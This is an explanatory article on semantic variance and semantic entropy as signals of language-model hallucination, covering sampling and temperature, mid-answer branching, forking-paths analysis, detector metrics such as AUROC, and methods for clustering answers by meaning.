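# Semantic variance as a runtime signal of hallucination in language model output

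## What the signal measures

Semantic variance measures how much a language model's outputs differ in meaning when the model answers the same prompt, or continues the same partial answer, several times. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, so readers can't easily spot the false parts from the writing alone. Comparing repeated outputs can help reveal them. If a model produces a different year each time it reaches the same point in the same sentence, the year the reader sees is probably a guess, and a system can flag it without looking anything up.

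### How a model writes

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the process as a loop. The model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus any answer text so far. It computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A part of the software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the loop repeats.

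A decoder can choose tokens greedily or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so under controlled conditions the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and its starting number, the seed, determines the whole series. Changing only the seed may therefore change the text.

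How differently depends on the temperature, a setting *T* that rescales the raw scores before the draw. If token *i* has the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
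|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 the decoder passes over the most probable token in more than a third of draws. At 0.5 it does so about 13% of the time, and as the temperature nears zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature never rules a token out, however, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even the least probable one keeps some chance of being chosen. Many decoders therefore trim the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so the set's size varies with the shape of the distribution, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding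 methods, explains.

Over twenty tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no probability, but a great many are sensible. Each token becomes part of the prefix for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the sentence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a distribution over texts gives a distribution of completions for every prefix that can occur. The answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution, and by itself it doesn't show what other draws would have looked like.

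### Hallucination and confabulation

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. Other writers also use the word for nonsense, or for text that departs from a source document. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues object that the word now covers failures with different causes. They single out one kind, confabulation, which is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed.

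One example is the medical question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions each time, a model sometimes correctly answers G12C and sometimes answers G12D, which differs by only one letter but is a different mutation and the wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues give a clearer example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of the paper's first author's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Any one of these answers would have looked plausible alone, but their disagreement shows that the model was unreliable on this question.

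Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so a model that has not retained a date knows little more than that the answer should look like one. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong right after that training. They add that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so later training has favoured guessing over abstaining. A guess with no pattern behind it may change when the model is sampled again, which makes it detectable. An error learned from the training data, such as a popular misconception, may appear in every sample, in which case resampling will not expose it.

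### Wording and meaning

Sampling several answers and counting how many are worded differently is a poor test for hallucination, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with three answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A program that compares strings of characters would count these as three different answers, even though they mean the same thing.

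*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) quantifies the problem using entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over a set of alternatives and is zero when one alternative has all of it. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy of the answers as strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris nine times out of ten. Adding together the probabilities of answers that share a meaning lowers the entropy to 0.33 in the second case and leaves it at 0.94 in the first.

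Token entropy, the entropy of the distribution over the next token, has the same problem. A model that might answer either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" splits its probability at the first token, which raises the entropy even though both sentences mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation and mills. The sampled answers were worded differently, but all of them placed these plants in the industrial sector. They also asked what the protein STARD10 does. In one sample, the protein regulated the cell's internal skeleton, in another it blocked a step in the shuffling of genes, and in a third it broke down fats. A measure based on wording flags both questions, while one that first groups the samples by meaning flags only the protein question. That flag is correct, because the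 model's actual answer, about yet another pathway, was wrong.

Two continuations are semantically equivalent if they have the same meaning in the given context, and a group of equivalent continuations is a meaning cluster. The context matters because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own but has the same meaning as the full sentence when it answers the question about France.

The method measures how sampled continuations spread across clusters, where each cluster holds continuations with the same meaning. Differences in wording within a cluster don't affect the result, so ten paraphrases of one claim have a semantic variance of zero. The variance is small when nine samples fall in one cluster and one in another, larger when they split five and five, and at its maximum for ten samples when each falls in its own cluster.

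Semantic variance is not variance in the statistical sense, which is the average squared distance from a mean. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) does use statistical variance, computed on token log-probabilities across repeated generations. This measures how unstable the model's probabilities are but does not compare the meanings of the generated texts.

The calculation also doesn't check the samples against any outside source. *SpanUQ* (2026) distinguishes hallucination detection, which gives a yes-or-no answer and often needs outside checking, from uncertainty estimation, which gives a continuous score from internal signals. Semantic variance is a form of uncertainty estimation. Suppose five samples contain G12C and five contain G12D. If only one can be right, at least half the samples are wrong, but the score doesn't show which ones. If all ten samples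 agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

### Where the idea came from

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, the best-known version of the measure, in 2023. Their method samples several answers, clusters them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the clusters. It doesn't require retraining the model or collecting labelled examples of errors. They tested it on short answers to trivia and reading-comprehension questions.

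In the 2024 *Nature* paper, the same Oxford group, OATML, extended the method to full-sentence answers, mathematical word problems and short biographies. It also added a version that counts the samples in each cluster, for models whose developers do not release token probabilities. In its blog post on the paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the group explains that it changed how it estimated the entropy because the new way worked much better in practice, and that it fixed bugs in its earlier code that had made the 2023 results look considerably worse than they should have.

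### How to grade a detector

Claims that a detector "works" are based on a few standard measures, and a small invented example is enough to define them. Suppose an answer has nine spans, where a span is a short stretch of text, such as a name, a date or a clause, that can be right or wrong by itself. Four spans are wrong, and the detector scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The other five are right, and it scores them 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0.

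If the detector flags every span that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four errors, a recall of 75%, and flags one of the five correct spans, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches the fourth error and raises recall to 100%, but the detector then flags three of the five correct spans, a false positive rate of 60%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. The example has twenty pairs of one error and one correct item, and the error scores higher in sixteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

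A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because errors are often rare. With the same recall of 75% and false positive rate of 20%, a detector run on a thousand spans, forty of them wrong, finds thirty errors and wrongly flags 192 correct spans. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first and then report recall. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does so at a rate of 10%.

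The labels behind these figures also need to be read with care. To test an automatic labelling procedure, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The procedure found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. A detector scored against such labels can therefore be marked wrong when it is right. Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer in their tests as an error to find, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot be expected to detect, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations. This is fair to the method, but both kinds of error are likely to matter equally to someone reading a false answer.

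### Before, during and after the answer

Before showing any answer, a system can check whether the model tends to answer the question arbitrarily. It can sample several complete answers and measure their spread, or it can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes less computation. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that can work from the question alone, so the system can send a risky question to a stronger model before the first one writes anything. The probe was more accurate when it could also read the answer, with AUROC rising from 0.87 to 0.94 on trivia questions put to Qwen-2.5-7B.

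A check can be thorough when it runs after the answer is complete. Farquhar and colleagues split finished biographies into single factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Other pipelines search the web for evidence on each claim. Obeso and colleagues report that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. The user may have read the text and acted on it before the check finishes.

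Detection during generation, which *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls online detection, falls between the two. The system must judge whether the span being generated is risky, which is the hardest of the three questions to answer. A long answer mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. Even in a short phrase such as "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. There is also little time for checking. OATML estimates that computing semantic entropy for a question takes about ten times as much computation as answering it, and a paragraph may contain dozens of spans that should be checked. Claims are also often incomplete until the sentence ends. Obeso and colleagues chose to flag entities such as names, dates and citations partly because these have clear boundaries and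 can be judged as they appear.

The last obstacle is particular to sampling. If a model writes the next sentence of a half-finished biography several times, the samples can differ widely in meaning even when the model has every fact right. Farquhar and colleagues explain that one sample may go on to the person's family and another to their profession, so the measured spread may reflect only indecision about which fact to mention first. The order of facts inflates the spread here, just as wording does when "Paris" and "It's Paris" are counted as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues' remedy was to turn each claim into a question, so that every sample addresses the same fact. This requires a finished claim, which a half-written sentence does not yet contain.

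## Sampling alternative continuations in the middle of an answer

A system can check an answer while the model is still writing it by pausing to sample several continuations, which the user doesn't see. The semantic variance score depends on the sampling temperature, where the system pauses, how many continuations it samples and how long they are.

### Where to branch

Branching at every token is the most thorough, but many tokens, such as the "of" in "the University of Oxford", have no real alternatives. Branching at the start of each sentence takes far fewer samples, but one sentence can contain a person, a place and a date, and a branch at its start lets all three vary at once.

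For factual text it makes more sense to branch just before a name, a date or some other detail that could be wrong. Obeso and colleagues did this when they adapted semantic entropy to long answers, as a comparison for their own probes. Their procedure for each entity is:

1. Cut the answer just before the entity and use the text up to there as the prefix.
2. Sample ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the original span.
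3. Have GPT-4.1 judge which continuations mean the same thing, and group them.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups. This is the span's score.

If the answer contains "She joined the faculty in 1978", the prefix ends at "in", and the ten continuations show which years the model might have written there. In answers by Llama-3.1-8B, the median span was five tokens long, and 90% of spans had 13 tokens or fewer. The continuations are therefore short, but if each is twice as long as the span, the ten together are twenty times its length.

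Cutting the answer just before a span works best when the span is short. One span in the data is "1999", and the words before it probably make clear that a year comes next. Another is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The prefix there may end at "She was", and a continuation about her marriage would fit just as well as one about the Academy. Long spans like this often came up when the people and institutions were real but the claimed relationship between them was false. For such errors it's hard to say where to cut.

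This method is also harder to use in a live system, which can't be sure that a date is coming until the model starts to write it. In this experiment, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had already marked the spans in finished answers. A live system could let the model finish the date, then go back to the token before it and sample from there, which would add a short delay.

Token probabilities can also be used to choose the branching point. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve answers to hard mathematics and science questions, not to detect errors. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens greedily. The program then finds the token where the model's confidence was lowest, judging by the probabilities of the ten most probable candidates, and draws 32 continuations from just before it. The final answer is the one that most continuations reach.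 Finding the branching point takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. The rule is less reliable for detecting hallucinations, since low confidence in a token may reflect a choice between two wordings of the same fact.

### How many continuations to draw

A small number of samples gives a noisy score. Suppose that 60% of all the continuations the model could produce agree with the date it wrote, so the true support fraction is 0.6. A system that draws *n* independent samples estimates this fraction with a standard error of

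$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

| Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

With ten samples, the estimate will often fall between 0.45 and 0.75. There is a 37% chance that five or fewer of the ten agree with the written date, even though the model's continuations agree with it more often than not. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

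Unanimous samples leave some doubt too. If the model would give a different date in a quarter of its continuations, ten samples will still all agree about 6% of the time. Ten samples are enough to distinguish a date the model almost always repeats from one it makes up each time, but they can't reliably distinguish a support fraction of 0.6 from 0.7.

### How long, and at what temperature

A continuation must be long enough to contain the whole span. If it stops after "Journal of the American", we can't tell which journal the model would have cited. Doubling the original length leaves room for a longer wording of the same fact, but it also lets in extra text. A strict comparison of the full texts would then count two continuations as different in meaning if they both gave the year as 1978 but went on to name different universities.

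Temperature affects the score more directly. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, with the same model and prefix, the chance that ten draws all pick the most probable token is about 1% at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 0.5. A threshold chosen at one temperature will therefore not work at another.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled their answers at temperature 1, with top-p set to 0.9 and top-k to 50. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and graded it for accuracy. They report that the method was not particularly sensitive to sampling details. Obeso and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for mathematics problems. An advantage of temperature 1 is that the samples follow the model's own probabilities, apart from any trimming of improbable tokens.

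### Forking paths analysis

The most detailed evidence on mid-answer sampling comes from research on how a model arrives at its final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single token can change that answer. For example, a model working out who the British head of state is will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it writes that the current year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024.

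Forking paths analysis begins with one complete answer, called the base path. At each token of that path, the program looks up the other tokens that had a reasonable chance of appearing there. It substitutes each one in turn and samples a batch of continuations to the end of the answer. A second language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

The program combines the results into an outcome distribution for every position, weighting each token's results by the token's probability. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If 90% of the continuations after the first token end in answer A, and 20% of those after the second do, the probability of A at that position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

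Bigelow and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found that the outcome distribution changed abruptly at many tokens. Some were content words, but others were punctuation marks or spaces. A system that branches only before names and dates would miss the changes at punctuation marks and spaces.

The analysis often takes millions of tokens for a single answer. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, examined how much of this sampling is necessary. The team used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with eight billion parameters each. They branched at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes much longer answers. At each branching point, they drew 200 continuations at temperature 1 for every next token with a probability of at least 5%. The dataset came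 to 1.77 billion tokens.

When only a few continuations were sampled at each token, most of the jumps in the outcome distribution from one token to the next were sampling noise rather than the model changing course. With hundreds of samples, the distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches of text, except at forks, where it changed sharply within one or a few tokens.

The noise also shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample count, as statistical theory predicts. The researchers took two questions with 1,000 samples per branch, divided the samples into separate groups and measured how far the groups' outcome distributions differed. On logarithmic axes, the plot of these differences against sample count had a slope of −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5. The standard errors in the table above come from the same rule.

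Because most stretches are stable, neighbouring positions can share their samples. Bigelow and colleagues wrote a program that first looks for forks and then averages over nearby positions between them. With a branch every four tokens and five samples at each, this smoothing had the same effect as taking five times as many samples. With 30 samples at each branch, it had the effect of taking 3.3 times as many, and with 100 it gave no benefit.

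Branching less often also saves computation, but it misses forks. Error here is the distance between the estimated outcome distribution and the 200-sample reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Near forks, with 30 samples per branch, the error rose from 0.07 with a branch every four tokens to 0.09 with one every eight and 0.16 with one every sixteen. It stayed at about 0.16 at wider spacings, because the analysis was already effectively missing the forks. At the largest forks, smoothing gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data.

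These results come from small models and questions with a fixed set of answers. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, and the code is public. The square-root rule should hold for other text, since it follows from drawing samples independently. Smoothing probably won't help as much elsewhere, because it works when samples from neighbouring positions measure nearly the same thing. They do in a multiple-choice problem, where every position leads to the same final question. In a biography, one span may be a birth year and the next a university, and averaging their samples would be meaningless. The smoothing also uses positions on both sides of each token, while a streaming system has only the earlier ones.

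### When the samples change the subject

The main obstacle to sampling in the middle of an answer is that a continuation may turn to a different fact instead of giving a different version of the same one. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem in biographies. Branching just before the span reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After "She was born in", one sample may continue with "1954" and another with "Leeds", which differ in meaning but can both be true. Similarly, in a list, if an author wrote six novels, the samples after "Her novels include" may name six different books without error.

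Some questions also have several right answers. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) gives the example of naming one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. One sample may describe the distance ladder, which uses certain stars and supernovae to measure the distances to galaxies. Another may describe delays in the light from distant quasars. Both methods are real, so a model that knows a lot about the subject could get a higher score than one that knows only a single method.

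Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions, which fixes the subject before sampling. They tested this method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had their own Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers labelled each one true or false by hand.

A claim about a birthplace might lead to the question "Where was she born?" For each question, the program grouped GPT-4's three new answers and the original claim by meaning, then computed the semantic entropy of the four. It then averaged the entropy over all the questions for that claim. Averaging reduces the effect of an ambiguous question, which can produce disagreement by itself.

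The resulting semantic entropy score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than P(True), a method that shows the model several possible answers and measures the probability it gives to "True" for the one under test. When the researchers discarded the claims each method rated most suspicious, semantic entropy left the most accurate set until about 20% of the claims were gone, after which P(True) did slightly better.

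This result is encouraging, but the test covers only 150 claims, all from short biographies written by one model. Claims about the same person may also tend to be right or wrong together, and they would then provide less evidence than 150 independent claims.

The method suits finished text much better than streaming. The system has to wait for the end of the sentence, then extract its claims, write questions for each, sample the answers and compare them. It could do this one sentence behind the model, but by then the user may have read the false statement. Span resampling can start much earlier because it skips these steps, but without a question, its samples may cover different subjects.

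### When the error is already in the prefix

The samples can also agree on a wrong answer, because every continuation starts from the same prefix. If the prefix contains an error, the continuations tend to follow from it. Suppose a biography gives a person's birth year as 1950 when it was 1960, and later says that she graduated at the age of 22. A system that resamples the graduation year may get 1972 every time, because the model adds 22 to the wrong birth year in each sample.

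The 2024 study by Bigelow and colleagues gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney, and hers was the most common name among the outcomes sampled at the start of GPT-3.5's answer. At token 34, the distribution suddenly shifted almost entirely to a wrong answer, the actress Mia Sara. Samples drawn after that token would have agreed almost completely, so the disagreement that could have served as a warning was visible only in samples drawn earlier.

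The same thing can happen inside a single span. If the model has written the "19" of a year, resampling from there can only reveal uncertainty about the last two digits. The system should therefore resample from before the span's first token. But agreement among the samples shows only that the model would normally write this span after this prefix, so the system has to check the earlier claims as well. A reconstructed question can avoid this problem if the system asks it without showing the model the earlier text. The model would then answer "When did she graduate?" without seeing the wrong birth year.

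Models also seem to settle on one line of continuation as they write, even when they haven't made an obvious error. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It shrinks as an answer gets longer. When Yang replaced the model's own prefix with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, but it fell again as the model continued writing.

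In another experiment, Yang interrupted a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice questions and resampled them from the 25th and the 200th token. Performance dropped substantially at both points. In a related experiment in the dissertation, majority voting over several continuations was more accurate when they branched early than when they branched late. Some of the variation a detector measures in late samples may therefore come from the interruption rather than from doubt about a fact.

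Al-Khalili and colleagues found, however, that later branching can lead to better answers, though their results varied by model. On graduate-level science questions, branching at the least confident token instead of at the very beginning raised the accuracy of Phi-4 from 67.3% to 70.1%, but lowered that of a different DeepSeek model from 66.9% to 62.1%. Yang branched at fixed positions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Both studies measured only the accuracy of final answers, not whether disagreement between late samples indicates false statements, so the effect of late branching on hallucination detection is still unclear.

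### Alternatives to plain sampling

Plain sampling often produces the same text more than once. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30–50% of samples were duplicates when answers were only two to four tokens long. Duplicates show that an answer is probable, but reading the probability directly from the model takes less compute.

Beam search can replace sampling. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them, producing a list of different candidates, each with its probability. In one illustration, a model has to name the singer of "Thriller". Two of five plain samples give Michael Jackson, for an estimated confidence of 0.4. Beam search finds both "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson", whose combined share of the probability is 0.58.

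Beam search ignores every answer outside its list, and this introduces an error of its own. The researchers show that its squared error is certain to be smaller than plain sampling's expected squared error if the *M* candidates together hold more than

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

of the total probability. The second term is the largest standard error that *M* random samples can have for a score between 0 and 1. For ten candidates, the threshold is 84%. Only 23% of the trivia questions they tested met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, and beam search often did better without it.

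With ten candidates, beam search improved the average results of all five tested scores on nearly all six models, though sometimes only slightly. One of these scores measures how far the alternatives differ from the answer the model gave, much like one minus the support fraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, beam search raised this score's share of the possible gain from rejecting bad answers from 51% to 54%. Beam search also did well with only three to five candidates, which is useful when time is short. Its advantage became negligible for answers of about seven tokens. Many names and dates are shorter than that, so the method might suit span resampling, but the researchers tested it only on short answers to questions. It also requires access to token probabilities.

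Beam search guarantees different texts, but not different meanings. Park and Cho's sampler aims for different meanings directly. It draws the first sample normally. For each later one, it lowers the probability of any next token that would bring the text closer in meaning to an earlier sample. If *p* is a token's original probability and *E* is the similarity to the closest earlier sample, from 0 to 1, the adjusted weight is

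$$p \times e^{-\lambda E}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure *E*, they use a small model that judges whether one text implies another, and they trained it further on texts cut off at random points so that it could handle unfinished sentences.

The penalty makes rare answers appear too often, so the method must correct for this afterwards. Suppose two one-token answers have original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty changes them to 0.55 and 0.45. Each sample of the first answer then gets a weight of 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45, and each sample of the second gets 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. With one sample of each, the corrected share of the first answer is 77%, close to its original probability of 80%.

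On four sets of questions, Park and Cho's method matched or beat the alternatives and found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples. It is less suited to streaming because each sample depends on the ones before it, so the system can't generate them in parallel. The system also has to run the similarity model repeatedly while generating each sample.

Another option is to change the prompt as well as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the seed, but they suggest rephrasing the question as an extension. In the middle of an answer, a system could reword the user's question, keep the partial answer and sample again. If a date in the answer changed with the wording, it would be as arbitrary as one that changed with the seed. But the new wording must keep the question's exact meaning. Park and Cho point out that asking for a way to measure the Hubble constant "using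 quasars" removes some of the ambiguity in the original question. A paraphrase that accidentally narrows the question could make the samples agree more, and one that broadens it could make them disagree, without any change in the model's knowledge.

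## Comparing meanings and computing a score

After sampling continuations, a system must decide which of them mean the same thing and then compute a score from the result. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that most research has focused on the formula for the score, while the methods are limited by how they compare meanings.

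Suppose a model is writing a short biography of Marie Curie and has reached the words "She won her first Nobel Prize in". The system samples ten continuations, all worded differently. Six mean 1903, three mean 1911 and one means 1901. The correct year is 1903, when Curie shared the physics prize. She won her second prize, for chemistry, in 1911.

### Testing whether two continuations mean the same

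Most methods test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Curie won in 1903" and "1903 was the year Curie won" entail each other, so a two-way test counts them as equivalent. "Curie won in December 1903" entails "Curie won in 1903", but not the reverse, so the test counts them as different.

Farquhar and colleagues compared two tools for judging whether two answers share a meaning. The first was DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model further trained on sentence pairs labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The program attaches the question to both answers and runs the model once in each direction to check whether each answer entails the other. The second tool was GPT-3.5, which receives the question and both answers and must reply with one of the same three labels. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with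 those of human raters. In their blog post, they add that comparing the meanings of two answers is generally much easier for a language model than answering the original question.

A bare "1903" needs the question for context. Continuations from the middle of an answer are nearly always fragments like this. A system can put the prefix back in front to form a full sentence, such as "She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903", which can entail or contradict another sentence.

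However, small entailment models are sensitive to form. Hoche and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs, each matching a model's correct full-sentence answer with the bare name from the answer key. The similarity score averaged only 0.27 out of 1. It averaged 0.29 for pairs of a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris.", and a much longer one. Hoche and colleagues were looking for weak spots, since they designed these tests to motivate their own comparison model. But mid-answer sampling also produces short fragments that must be compared with longer ones.

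A comparison can also be too strict or too lenient for the question. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model correctly answered 1 October 1998. One sample gave only the year. The clustering separated the year from the exact date, and the method wrongly flagged the answer. In another case, the comparison treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The correct answer is the brain. The central nervous system also includes the spinal cord, so merging the two answers hid a real disagreement.

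Looser rules would fix the BSkyB case but make the encephalitis case worse. Whether a day and a year count as the same depends on what the reader needs, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples before using the method in production.

### Grouping continuations into clusters

Farquhar and colleagues build clusters greedily. The program takes the continuations one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. If the continuation matches one of these, it joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one. When all ten continuations agree, this takes nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

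The shortcut assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. True equivalence has this property, but a model's judgments of it often don't. Suppose one of the six continuations for 1903 instead reads "around 1902", and the model judges it equivalent to both 1903 and 1901. If the program processes "around 1902" first, both years join its cluster. If it comes last, 1903 and 1901 already have separate clusters, and it joins only one of them. The same ten texts can therefore get different scores depending on their order. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) gives this weakness as one reason to avoid greedy clustering.

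Clustering by connected components removes the dependence on order. The program compares every pair of answers, links those that match, and treats all answers joined by a path of links as one cluster. But if "around 1902" matches both "1901" and "1903", all three always end up in the same cluster. Longer chains of near-equivalents can join answers with clearly different meanings.

Single linkage merges two clusters when their most similar pair of members is similar enough. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can connect unrelated clusters, and that complete linkage, which looks at the least similar pair, is too sensitive to outliers. The paper uses average linkage, which merges two clusters only when their members are similar enough on average.

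Their method compares embeddings instead of testing entailment. It turns each answer, together with its question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the threshold for merging is 0.95. In one example, six answers name the third planet from the sun. Three favour Earth, two Saturn and one Mars, so there should be three clusters. Embeddings produce these three, but two-way entailment produces five. For instance, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one because it doesn't mention Earth.

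Embeddings have a different weakness, because they mostly capture the subject of a text. Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, and the contradictory versions still had an average similarity of 0.91 to the originals. A threshold of 0.95 would separate an average pair of this kind, but only narrowly. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that 0.95 worked best among the thresholds they tried, but their evidence is rather circular because they also marked an answer as correct only if its embedding had a similarity above 0.95 to that of the reference answer.

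Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model specifically to compare facts. They sampled several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark each one as correct or incorrect. During training, the encoder learned to place two correct answers to the same question close together and an incorrect one further away. If *a* and *b* are correct answers and *w* is a wrong one, the training loss is

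$$\max\big(0,\; \text{sim}(a,w) - \text{sim}(a,b) + 0.2\big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the correct pair is more similar than the mixed pair by at least 0.2. This assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which isn't true of questions such as how to measure the Hubble constant.

The encoder processes each answer once instead of every pair, so comparing twenty answers takes about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.1. With the entropy formula unchanged, the new comparison method raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73. This is good evidence that the comparison method matters, although the baseline was a small entailment model rather than a stronger one such as GPT-3.5.

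### Semantic entropy

With the clusters in place, the simplest form of the score needs only a count. Discrete semantic entropy takes each cluster's share of the samples, *p<sub>c</sub>*, and computes

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

For the Curie continuations, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If the program treated each of the ten wordings as a separate meaning, each would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Grouping by meaning therefore removes more than half of the apparent uncertainty.

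Clustering mistakes noticeably change the entropy. If three of the six continuations for 1903 give the full date of the ceremony, 10 December 1903, and a strict comparison puts them in a separate cluster, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31. If "around 1902" merges the clusters for 1903 and 1901, the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.61.

The probability-weighted form replaces the counts with the model's own probabilities. The probability of a continuation *s* is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program adds up these values within each cluster and divides by the total over all samples:

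$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} P(s)}{\sum_{s} P(s)}$$

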